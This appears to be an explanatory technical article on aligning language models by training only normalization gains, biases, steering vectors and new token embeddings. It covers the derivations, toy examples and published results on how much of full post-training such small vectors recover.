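# Tuning only normalization, bias and embedding parameters to align language models

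## Which parameters are these, and why train only them?

A large language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The computation depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, nearly all of which are in large weight matrices. Some parameters are used as single vectors: gains that rescale the model's internal activations, biases that shift them, and embeddings that each represent one vocabulary item. Several research groups have trained only some of these vectors, keeping every weight matrix frozen (unchanged during training), and still made a model behave much more like a chat assistant or a solver of mathematics problems.

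### What post-training does to a base model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a definition of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

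Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes behaviour. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. In preference tuning, which comes next, people or other models compare pairs of whole responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. Each of these stages can normally change every weight in the network.

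### Where the gains, biases and embeddings sit

Meta's Llama is a convenient example because so much later code borrows from it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 164 language-model architectures in Hugging Face transformers, a standard library of open model code, and found 47 that take at least one core block from Llama. Some of that borrowing is a coding convention of the library, but nearly all current models share the same basic design, which Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe formally in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*.

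The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and computes a weighted mix of the values. Only attention moves information between positions. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function that sets how active each unit is, and projects the result back down to 4,096. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream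 into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

Gains belong to the normalization layers. Before attention or the MLP reads the stream, a normalization layer brings the vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. In the version that Llama uses, called RMSNorm, coordinate $i$ of a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates becomes

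$$g_i \cdot \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector $g$ is the norm gain. The first Llama model, which *LLaMA* (2023) describes, normalized the input of attention and of the MLP, so every layer has two gain vectors. One more sits just before the unembedding.

A bias is a constant added after a matrix multiplication, the $b$ in $Wx + b$. Older models had them everywhere. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) list biases in the query, key and value projections, the MLP and the normalization layers of BERT, an earlier text-classifying model. Most developers have since dropped them. Budzinskiy and colleagues compare thirteen models, from the original transformer (2017) to Ministral 3 (2026). All thirteen have norm gains, but none of the eight released after BLOOM (2022) has a bias in its MLP. Alibaba's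 Qwen models kept biases in attention the longest. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the developers kept them in the query, key and value projections to help the model extrapolate. Türkoğlu notes that the developers removed these biases in Qwen3. Qwen3 also added normalization of the queries and keys, which has its own gains.

"Bias-only" tuning covers two different procedures. In BERT, it meant training the bias terms that pretraining had already set. Llama models have no bias terms, so researchers add new ones and train those. They usually add a vector $s_\ell$ to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at the end of each layer $\ell$, which gives $h_\ell + s_\ell$, with the same $s_\ell$ at every position and for every input. A bias vector added there is also called a steering vector.

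Developers routinely add special tokens to the vocabulary to mark whose turn it is in a conversation or to trigger a desired behaviour, and each token needs its own embedding vector. An input embedding is enough if the token will only appear in the prompt. If the model must also produce the token, the unembedding matrix needs a row for it too. That row is a second trainable vector in models that keep the input embedding and unembedding matrices separate, as Qwen's first release did.

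A gain stretches or shrinks coordinates, a bias shifts activations by a fixed amount, and a new embedding changes the input to the frozen layers at one position.

### How few numbers this is

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of width 4,096. Each layer contains two normalizations, and one more follows the last layer, so the model has 65 gain vectors of length 4,096.

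| Trainable part of Llama-3.1-8B | Numbers | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| All norm gains (65 × 4,096) | 266,240 | 0.003% |
| One added bias vector per layer (32 × 4,096) | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
| Input embedding of one new token | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| LoRA at its smallest setting | about 3 million | 0.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion | 100% |

The shares shrink as models grow, because the number of parameters in a matrix grows with the square of the model's width, while the number in a vector grows only in proportion to the width. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count 80,640 gains in a Llama-style model with 1.03 billion parameters. That is about 0.008% of the model, more than twice the share in the 8B model.

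The table includes LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, because it is the standard way to train a small number of parameters and the method researchers usually compare these vectors to. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $AB$, so that the layer uses $W + AB$. The matrix $A$ is tall and narrow, $B$ is short and wide, and the small dimension they share is the rank $r$. For a matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, the correction has $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ parameters. One MLP matrix in the 8B Llama has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, almost 59 million, and a rank-1 correction to it has 18,432. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of about 3 million for the whole 8B Llama at rank 1. The total grows with the rank, and for the similar-sized Qwen2.5-7B, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports 2.5 million at rank 1 and 81 million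 at rank 32. LoRA also differs from a bias in that its correction multiplies the layer's input, so what it adds to the output varies from token to token, whereas a bias always adds the same vector.

### Measuring how much of the behaviour comes back

A raw score means little here without two others beside it, the score of the untouched base model and the score after full tuning. The recovery fraction combines the three:

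$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{restricted score} - \text{base score}}{\text{fully tuned score} - \text{base score}}$$

The fraction of full tuning's gain that restricted training recovers is zero if the restricted training achieved nothing, and one if it did as well as training every weight. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model scored 1.08%, full tuning raised this to 76.49%, and training one bias vector per layer raised it to 70.36%. The bias vectors gained 69.28 points and full tuning gained 75.41, so the fraction is 0.92. When they trained and tested the same model on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the fraction was 0.80. It can also exceed one. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.51%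 on MATH before training, 44.48% with full tuning and 51.39% with bias vectors, a fraction of 1.16. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to the regularizing effect of updating so few parameters.

The fraction is useful but easy to overinterpret, mainly because of the base score. In that GSM8K experiment, an answer counted only if it was correct and enclosed in a particular box notation, so a base model got no credit for a correct answer it didn't box. Some of the 75-point improvement therefore probably comes from better formatting rather than better arithmetic, and the fraction includes both.

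Reported base scores can also differ for the same model and benchmark. Morris and colleagues report an untrained score of 76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K in one experiment and 88.2% in another, where they took the baseline from a different group's work. Training 13 parameters brought the model to about 91% or 92% in both experiments, a gain of 15 points over the first baseline and less than 4 over the second.

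Any restricted method also looks good when compared with a poorly tuned full run, and Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings. Sometimes the reference model was trained by a different procedure. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vector per controlled layer recovers over 85% of the gain on most of its tasks. Those vectors were trained to imitate a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, which is easier than finding the behaviour from rewards alone. They did much worse when the model they imitated had some other kind of training.

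### Why anyone would train so little

One reason to train so few parameters is to save memory and storage. The standard optimizer keeps two extra numbers for every trainable parameter, which comes to some 16 billion when training all of an 8B model and about 262,000 when training one bias vector per layer. Sinii and colleagues cite this memory saving and the reduced traffic between processors as the practical benefit. At two bytes per number, the 32 bias vectors take up about 260 kilobytes, against 16 gigabytes for a second copy of the model, so a single frozen model can serve many users or tasks, each with its own small file. Ben-Zaken and colleagues imagined chips with the frozen weights wired in and only the biases left adjustable.

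These savings are more limited than the parameter counts suggest. Each training step still runs the whole network forward, and training a vector in an early layer still requires backpropagating through every layer above it. A rank-1 LoRA file is already only about 6 megabytes. Someone who only wanted an affordable assistant would have little reason to use anything smaller, except perhaps at the scale of Morris and colleagues' example, in which adapters a tenth of the size let a server hold ten times as many in memory.

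The second motive, which accounts for most of the interest, is scientific. In 2021, Ben-Zaken and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning teaches a model new capabilities or exposes ones it already acquired in pretraining. They trained only the biases of BERT, under 0.1% of its parameters, together with a small output layer for each task. On the validation sets of GLUE, a collection of sentence-classification tasks, the larger BERT averaged 84.2 this way and 84.1 with full fine-tuning. They took this as support for the view that fine-tuning exposes existing capabilities. Classifying sentences is a modest test, though, and the same question now arises for chat assistants and reasoning models, where the answer matters much more.

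### The hypothesis

Suppose a hidden unit in a base model becomes active when the text compares two quantities. Training might rescale the unit, making its output larger so that it has more influence on the choice of the next token. Training might instead re-gate the unit, lowering its threshold or changing its inputs so that it activates in contexts where it used to be inactive. Both changes reuse a unit learned in pretraining. New computation would be a function of the input that no rescaling or re-gating of the frozen units could produce, such as a procedure for carrying digits in a model that previously had no such procedure in any form.

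The hypothesis is that post-training mainly rescales and re-gates existing computation and adds little or none. If so, acting as an assistant and habitually reasoning step by step are latent capabilities of the base model, things it can do but does not do under ordinary prompting.

Small vectors are used as evidence about what full post-training does. A gain or bias vector seems too small to build new features, so it must work by turning existing ones up, down, on or off. Training such vectors alone recovers most of what full post-training achieves, so full post-training probably does much the same thing less efficiently. Sinii and colleagues call the premise that a steering vector can only amplify features already in the network a "working assumption", and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) likewise describes it as the common view of such vectors. The conclusion, however, is about fully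 tuned models, in which training could change every matrix.

People who work on post-training had reached a similar view. Under what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, post-training amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. The small share of compute used for post-training makes this plausible. DeepSeek's R1, an early and influential reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. But that share has been growing since, and Lambert expects the theory to hold only for lighter recipes that specialize an existing model, not for the compute-heavy training of frontier systems.

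## What can a gain, a bias or a new token embedding change in the computation?

What we can infer about full post-training from tuning small vectors depends on what those vectors can do in a frozen network. Short derivations answer most of this question for a single layer, but stacked layers are harder to analyze.

### Gains rescale the columns of every matrix that reads them

Write $n = x/\mathrm{rms}(x)$ for the normalized input. The gain vector $g$ multiplies it coordinate by coordinate, and a weight matrix $W$ then multiplies the result:

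$$W(g \odot n) = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is the diagonal matrix with $g$ on its diagonal, so $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is $W$ with each column $j$ scaled by $g_j$. Training the gain from $g$ to $g'$ therefore has the same effect as keeping the old gain and multiplying each column $j$ of $W$ by $g'_j/g_j$. Column $j$ holds the weights on coordinate $j$ for all the outputs, so their sensitivity to that coordinate changes by the same factor.

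Changing the gains from $g$ to $g'$ is equivalent to adding $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g'-g)$ to the matrix $W$ that follows. If every gain changes, this update has the same rank as $W$, which may be full rank. LoRA at a small rank cannot make such an update, but it has more degrees of freedom. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of independent dimensions in a rank-$r$ correction to an $m \times n$ matrix as $r(m+n-r)$. For one MLP matrix of the 8B Llama at rank 1, that is 18,431, compared with 4,096 for the gain vector.

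For example, let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, so that each output copies one input. Gains of (2, 3) add 1 and 2 to the diagonal entries. This change has rank 2, so rank-1 LoRA cannot produce it. But rank-1 LoRA can put a 1 in the top right corner, so that the first output also depends on the second input. Gains cannot do that, because multiplying a zero entry leaves it at zero.

The 4,096 gains are also shared. Wang and colleagues point out that one normalization feeds the query, key and value projections together, and another feeds both of the matrices that expand the vector in a Llama MLP (a "gate" and an "up" projection, whose outputs the layer multiplies). In the 8B model those two matrices have about 117 million entries between them. In attention the gain even enters the same score twice. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, before scaling and position encoding,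 is

$$n_i^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_Q^\top W_K\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n_j$$

Doubling every gain doubles the values and quadruples the attention scores, so the softmax puts more weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Changing a gain to make a head more selective about one coordinate also changes what the head copies from that coordinate.

Gains help during pretraining, even though $W$ could absorb them and Wang and colleagues prove that they add nothing to what a Llama-style layer can express. A 120-million-parameter Llama without gains finished pretraining with a loss 0.028 higher than with them, or 0.015 higher after a new search for the best learning rate. A blog post by lucaslingle, *Parametric or Nonparametric RMSNorm?*, reports a similar gap for a larger model (2.253 without gains, 2.240 with them).

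Wang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified linear model. Let $w_j$ be column $j$ of the matrix, $a_j = g_j w_j$ the effective column and $a^*_j$ its ideal value. Without a gain, gradient descent moves the column at a velocity of $a^*_j - a_j$. With a gain, the velocity is

$$(g_j^2 I + w_j w_j^\top)(a^*_j - a_j)$$

which is larger and grows as training proceeds. The first term comes from updates to the matrix and the second from updates to the gain. Freezing the matrix removes the first term, and $w_j w_j^\top$ alone can only move a column along the line on which it already lies. So gains speed up pretraining because the matrix moves too, and in gains-only tuning that help is gone.

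Everything so far concerns what Wang and colleagues call input-norm gains, which come directly before a matrix. Some newer models also have output-norm gains, with no matrix directly after them. Gemma 3 normalizes the output of attention and of the MLP before adding it to the residual stream, and both Gemma 3 and Qwen3 normalize queries and keys. An output-norm gain on the MLP directly sets how much the MLP adds to each coordinate, so doubling the gain doubles that amount without changing any hidden unit in that layer. Normalization removes differences in length among queries and among keys, so their gains determine how large the attention scores can get and therefore how sharp attention can be.

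Input-norm and output-norm gains also behave differently in training. In half-billion-parameter Gemma models, Wang and colleagues found that weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters toward zero, helped when applied to input-norm gains but hurt when applied to output-norm gains. They attribute the harm to lost expressivity. Training all the gains therefore gives finer control over a Gemma model than over a Llama model.

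### Biases in attention

In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023), Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür work out what each bias in an attention layer does. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, with the weights summing to 1, and $v_j$ the value there. Adding a bias $b_v$ to every value gives

$$\sum_j a_j (v_j + b_v) = \sum_j a_j v_j + b_v$$

The bias shifts the layer's output by the same vector, whatever the layer attends to. Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025) note in *BEFT* that a bias on the output projection, the matrix that combines the heads, could have an equivalent effect.

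A key bias has no effect in the original form of attention. The score for position $j$ becomes $q \cdot (k_j + b_k) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot b_k$. The extra term is the same for every $j$, and adding a constant to all the scores leaves the softmax unchanged. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) derived this, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calls it well known.

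A query bias does change the attention weights, because $(q + b_q) \cdot k_j = q \cdot k_j + b_q \cdot k_j$ and the second term varies with $j$. That term depends on the token at $j$ but not on the token doing the attending, so it makes a head favour tokens with some property that the frozen key matrix already extracts, at every query position.

Namazifar and colleagues checked these results by overwriting the biases of trained models with random numbers between -5 and 5. They took versions of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned for three classification tasks:

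| Accuracy after overwriting | Nothing | Key biases | Query biases | Value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% | 31.8% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 36.8% |

Freezing the key biases during bias-only tuning of BART-large, a text-generating model, removed 11% of the trainable parameters and made no significant difference to the summaries.

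Huang and colleagues argue that even a query bias has limited influence, because attention in trained models is usually sharp. The sensitivity of a softmax weight $a_j$ to its own score is $a_j(1-a_j)$, which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. A small shift in the scores therefore hardly changes the weights when attention is sharp. This argument covers only small shifts, and the large random query biases in the table did a great deal of damage. Finding out which bias trains best in practice requires experiments.

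The cancellation of the key bias also fails in most current models, because they use rotary position encoding. This method rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their product reflects the distance between them. If the model adds the biases first and rotates afterwards, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is $(q_m + b_q)^\top R_{n-m} (k_n + b_k)$, where $R_{n-m}$ is the rotation for that distance. It expands into four terms:

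$$q_m^\top R_{n-m} k_n + b_q^\top R_{n-m} k_n + q_m^\top R_{n-m} b_k + b_q^\top R_{n-m} b_k$$

Both terms with $b_k$ now vary with $n$, so they no longer cancel, as 苏剑林 (Jianlin Su, 2023) explains in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*. Neither contains $k_n$, so the key bias can make a head prefer certain distances but not certain words. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) isolates the same position-dependent term in a model that matches images to text, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) must account for it in the attention scores of Pythia, a family of models with both biases and rotary encoding.

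The effect can be large. Su trained two small models on texts of 512 tokens, one with query and key biases and one without. At that length they predicted the next token about equally well (52.8% with biases and 52.4% without), but at 4,096 tokens the model with biases scored 39.6% and the other 17.9%. According to a later note on Su's post, these gains are unstable, but the result fits the reason Qwen's developers gave for keeping such biases. Huang and colleagues extend an analysis based on the simple cancellation to LLaMA2-7B, but that model uses rotary encoding, so a bias on its key projection does not cancel exactly.

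### Biases before a nonlinearity

When a steering vector $s$ is added to the residual stream $h$, the next layer normalizes $h + s$ and passes the result to all three attention projections. The vector therefore acts as a query bias, a key bias and a value bias at once, in proportions that the frozen matrices determine. The value part reaches the output whatever the attention weights are, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* uses this to trace where a trained vector acts. Normalization complicates this a little because it divides by the size of $h + s$, so a large $s$ also shrinks everything else in the layer's input.

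A bias in the MLP shifts the threshold at which a hidden unit becomes active. ReLU, a simple nonlinearity, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$ is active when $w \cdot x$ exceeds $-b$, so raising $b$ makes it active for more inputs. Llama uses a smoother function, so its hidden units become active gradually.

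Adding a vector $s$ to the residual stream shifts unit $i$ by $w_i \cdot s$, apart from the effect of normalization. The 8B Llama has 14,336 hidden units per layer and $s$ has only 4,096 coordinates, so training cannot set each threshold independently. It can find a direction that lowers many useful thresholds together, but that direction also determines how the other thresholds change.

### New tokens and the attention they receive

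A new input embedding has no effect on a text that lacks its token, because the model never looks the vector up. When the token does occur, the embedding doesn't affect earlier positions, because each position attends only to itself and those before it. It can affect later positions only through attention. Gains and biases, by contrast, act at every position of every text.

A token that the model has to produce also needs its output row in the unembedding matrix, and sometimes only that row. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model with a stop symbol that never appears in the middle of a sequence, so no layer reads its input embedding. In a multi-turn chat, however, an end-of-turn token stays in the context after the model produces it, so its input embedding matters too.

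The output row affects even texts that lack the token. If $u$ is the new row and $h$ the final state of the stream, the token's score is $u \cdot h$, which adds a term to the softmax denominator. If the new token gets probability $p$, the probability of every other token is multiplied by $1-p$, and the ratios between them stay the same. The score is a linear function of $h$, which the frozen network computes. Training the row can therefore teach the model to stop at the right place only if the states at the end of a good answer already differ from other states in some consistent direction.

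### What a prefix can and cannot change

Most theory about new tokens comes from work on soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed in the input where token embeddings would go. Prefix tuning learns vectors for the extra positions at every layer. A single new token at the start of the text is a soft prompt of length one. Every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to the new token.

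*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that for any vocabulary of $V$ tokens there is a transformer in which one learned vector can select any of the $V^V$ possible maps from an input token to an output token, while an ordinary token can select at most $V$ of them. But Petrov and colleagues designed this transformer for the proof. The vector holds a lookup table with one coordinate per possible input, and the network only retrieves the right entry. In LLaMA-7B, they got 24,426 different completions from all 32,000 ordinary tokens and at least 46,812 by varying one vector.

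Given an arbitrary pretrained model, the possibilities are narrower. Suppose position $i$ gives weight $A_{ij}$ to position $j$ and the attention output is $t_i$. Now put a learned vector $s$ in front of the text, and let $\alpha_i$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to it. The scores among the original tokens have not changed, and the softmax only has an extra term to share its total with, so the new weights and output are

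$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half the head's attention, those weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and their ratios stay the same. The output moves halfway toward $W_V s$, which doesn't depend on the text. A prefix therefore resembles a value bias, except that $\alpha_i$ varies with the attending token. Several prefix vectors can move the output in several directions, and *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) calculates that a head gets a full-rank update once the prefix has as many vectors as the head has dimensions.

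In one illustration of this limit, Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer with a single attention head to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix tuning scored 0% on that task. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

Another model was trained on four tasks with no indication of which one to do: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Its output matched the intended task about a quarter of the time. One prefix vector per task raised the accuracy to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model with the same training, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on a combination of two of the tasks, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, but only 1% on a task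 that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. Rank-1 LoRA on the MLPs scored 92% on that task with the same number of trainable parameters, so the prefix evidently didn't fail for lack of parameters.

This is the clearest evidence that a small set of parameters can select among existing skills but fail to create a new one. However, the experiments used toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. Two other theoretical results support the same conclusion. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no learned prompt can make a fixed one-layer transformer memorize certain small datasets. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues argue that a pretrained model behaves like a Bayesian predictor, and that a prompt conditions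 it on one of the possibilities it learned in pretraining. They also argue that for some target tasks no prompt is good enough and only changing the weights helps.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of this. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably, and longer prefixes had a larger effect. The two results are compatible because the theorem fixes only the ratios of attention among the original tokens within one layer. The prefix can still take attention away from all of them. It can also change attention in the next layer, as Petrov and colleagues show themselves. The output of the first layer now contains some of the constant vector $W_V s$, so the second layer's scores gain one term that depends only on the query position and another that depends only on the key position. The second term works like a query bias and can reorder the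 tokens, but the frozen matrices still compare two tokens by the same rule.

The theorem stops applying sooner for chat markers. A marker that follows the user's message attends to it, so above the first layer the marker's state depends on what the user wrote, and the vector it contributes is no longer constant. Petrov and colleagues exclude this case. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) shows that, for one token in a Gemma-style block, removing a piece of context gives exactly the same output if the gate and up matrices receive rank-1 changes and a gain vector is reset. The required changes differ from token to token, so a marker can have effects at each position that one fixed gain vector could not.

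### Rescaling, re-gating and new computation in one small unit

Suppose a hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, where the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 and normalization is ignored. The unit is active only when both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND. The weights (1, 1) are frozen, but training can change the bias and the gains on the inputs.

| $x_1, x_2$ | Original unit | Bias raised by 1 | Gains of (2, 0) | XOR |
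|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | on |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | on |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | off |

Raising the bias by 1 gives OR, a unit that is active when at least one input is 1. Gains of (2, 0) make the unit follow $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$. No choice of gains $g_1$ and $g_2$ and bias $b$ gives XOR, which is active when exactly one input is 1. XOR requires $g_1 + b > 0$ and $g_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $g_1 + g_2 + 2b > 0$. It also requires $b \le 0$ and $g_1 + g_2 + b \le 0$, which add up to $g_1 + g_2 + 2b \le 0$ and contradict the first sum.

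The example allows exact definitions. Let a frozen unit compute $u(x) = \phi(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity.

- Rescaling replaces $u(x)$ with $c\,u(x)$ for some constant $c \ge 0$. The unit responds to the same inputs, more strongly or more weakly, and $c = 0$ switches it off.
- Re-gating replaces it with $\phi((g \odot w) \cdot x + b')$ in a way that changes which inputs make it active. The steps from AND to OR and from AND to copying $x_1$ are both re-gating.
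- New computation is a function of the input that no rescaling or re-gating of the frozen units gives. For this one unit, XOR is new computation.

These notions don't correspond exactly to the types of parameter. Gains scale a unit's inputs, which can change the function it computes. Gains of (2, 2) with the bias left at -1.5 turn AND into OR, because the inputs have grown and the threshold has not. Gains of (2, 0) change the direction in which the unit reads its input, from $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$. The direction also changes in a language model whenever a feature is spread over many coordinates of the stream and the gains on those coordinates change unequally.

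The effect of multiplying a unit's input also depends on the nonlinearity. With ReLU, a positive factor only rescales the output, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Li and colleagues show that with GELU, a smooth alternative, this equality holds only for the factors 0 and 1. Any other factor changes the shape of the unit's response, so pure rescaling is an idealization in models with smooth units.

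The toy example overstates what gains can do, because only one unit uses them, so they fully control both of its weights. If a second unit needed $x_2$, gains of (2, 0) would remove it from that unit's input too. In the 8B Llama, 14,336 units per layer share each gain vector.

### Several layers blur the distinction

With two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and an output of $h_1 - h_2$, the network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four rows of the table, so it computes OR. A gain of 2 on $h_2$ changes the output to $h_1 - 2h_2$, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the network now computes XOR. Every weight is still frozen, and the gain only doubles the strength of one existing unit.

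Training only the biases could not have produced XOR. XOR requires $h_1 - h_2$ to rise and then fall as the sum $x_1 + x_2$ goes from 0 to 2, but the difference either never falls or never rises, wherever training moves the two thresholds. Whether a function counts as new computation thus depends on which units the frozen network contains and which parameters can be trained.

The definition therefore supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. Computing XOR in the two-unit network counts as rescaling under this definition, but it is hard to call XOR a latent capability of a network that computed OR on every input. Training the gain combined existing parts into a function the network had never computed. A large model has far more parts, and theorems about wide random networks show how much recombining them can achieve.

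A constant change also starts to vary with the input as it passes through the network. In the AND unit, raising the bias by 1 raises the output by 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on the four inputs, so the next layer receives a shift that depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured this drift in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A steering vector added at one layer produced nearly the same shift for every token at the next layer, with a cosine similarity to the average shift of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The similarity fell over the following layers but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again toward the last layers. The shift therefore kept some common direction across tokens, but it was almost at right angles to the vectors trained for the later layers.

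## How much can normalization gains recover on their own?

Most of the evidence on training only normalization parameters comes from text classifiers and from models that answer questions about images. "LayerNorm tuning" also trains gains and biases in BERT but only gains in Llama, because the two models normalize differently. LayerNorm, which BERT uses, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm keeps the scaling but doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use RMSNorm.

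### The classifier results

In *LayerNorm*, ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024) tuned all of BERT-large on each GLUE task and measured how far each component's parameters moved on average, to find out which component matters most in fine-tuning. Each BERT layer has one LayerNorm after attention and another, called the output LayerNorm, after the MLP. The output LayerNorm moved farthest on most tasks.

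They also ranked the components by Fisher information, which they estimated before any fine-tuning. For a parameter $\theta$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, it is

$$F_\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_\theta \log p(y \mid x))^2\big]$$

This is the squared slope of the log-probability of the correct label, averaged over the labelled examples, so a high value means a small change to the parameter has a large effect on the predictions. The output LayerNorm again ranked first, followed by the LayerNorm after attention. Both rankings use averages per parameter, which favours vectors because one gain affects a coordinate everywhere the model uses it, while one entry in a matrix of a million affects a single connection.

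Training gives better evidence than either ranking. ValizadehAslani and Liang trained only the output LayerNorms and compared the result with full tuning, bias-only tuning, and a control that trained the same number of randomly chosen parameters. The table gives GLUE test scores.

| What they trained | Trainable numbers | Mean of nine scores | SST-2 (sentiment) | RTE (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
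| Whole model | 333,581,314 | 80.9 | 91.8 | 70.6 |
| Biases | 274,434 | 79.9 | 92.8 | 68.7 |
| Output LayerNorms | 51,202 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 68.2 |
| Random selection | 51,202 | 75.7 | 92.4 | 56.2 |

A recovery fraction makes little sense here, because a classifier with a new output layer has no meaningful score before training. The random control can serve as the baseline instead, and LayerNorm tuning closes about two thirds of the gap between that control and full tuning. The advantage over random parameters comes mostly from the tasks with the least data. On SST-2, with about 67,000 training examples, the choice of parameters hardly mattered. On RTE, with about 2,500 examples and two possible answers, training the random selection did little better than guessing.

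ValizadehAslani and Liang report no significant difference between LayerNorm and bias-only tuning. But their statistical test compared two sets of nine scores without pairing them by task, and scores range from about 54 on the hardest task to 93 on the easiest. That spread would hide any realistic difference between the methods. LayerNorm tuning scored lower than bias-only tuning on eight of the nine measures, though the differences are small and it used a fifth as many parameters.

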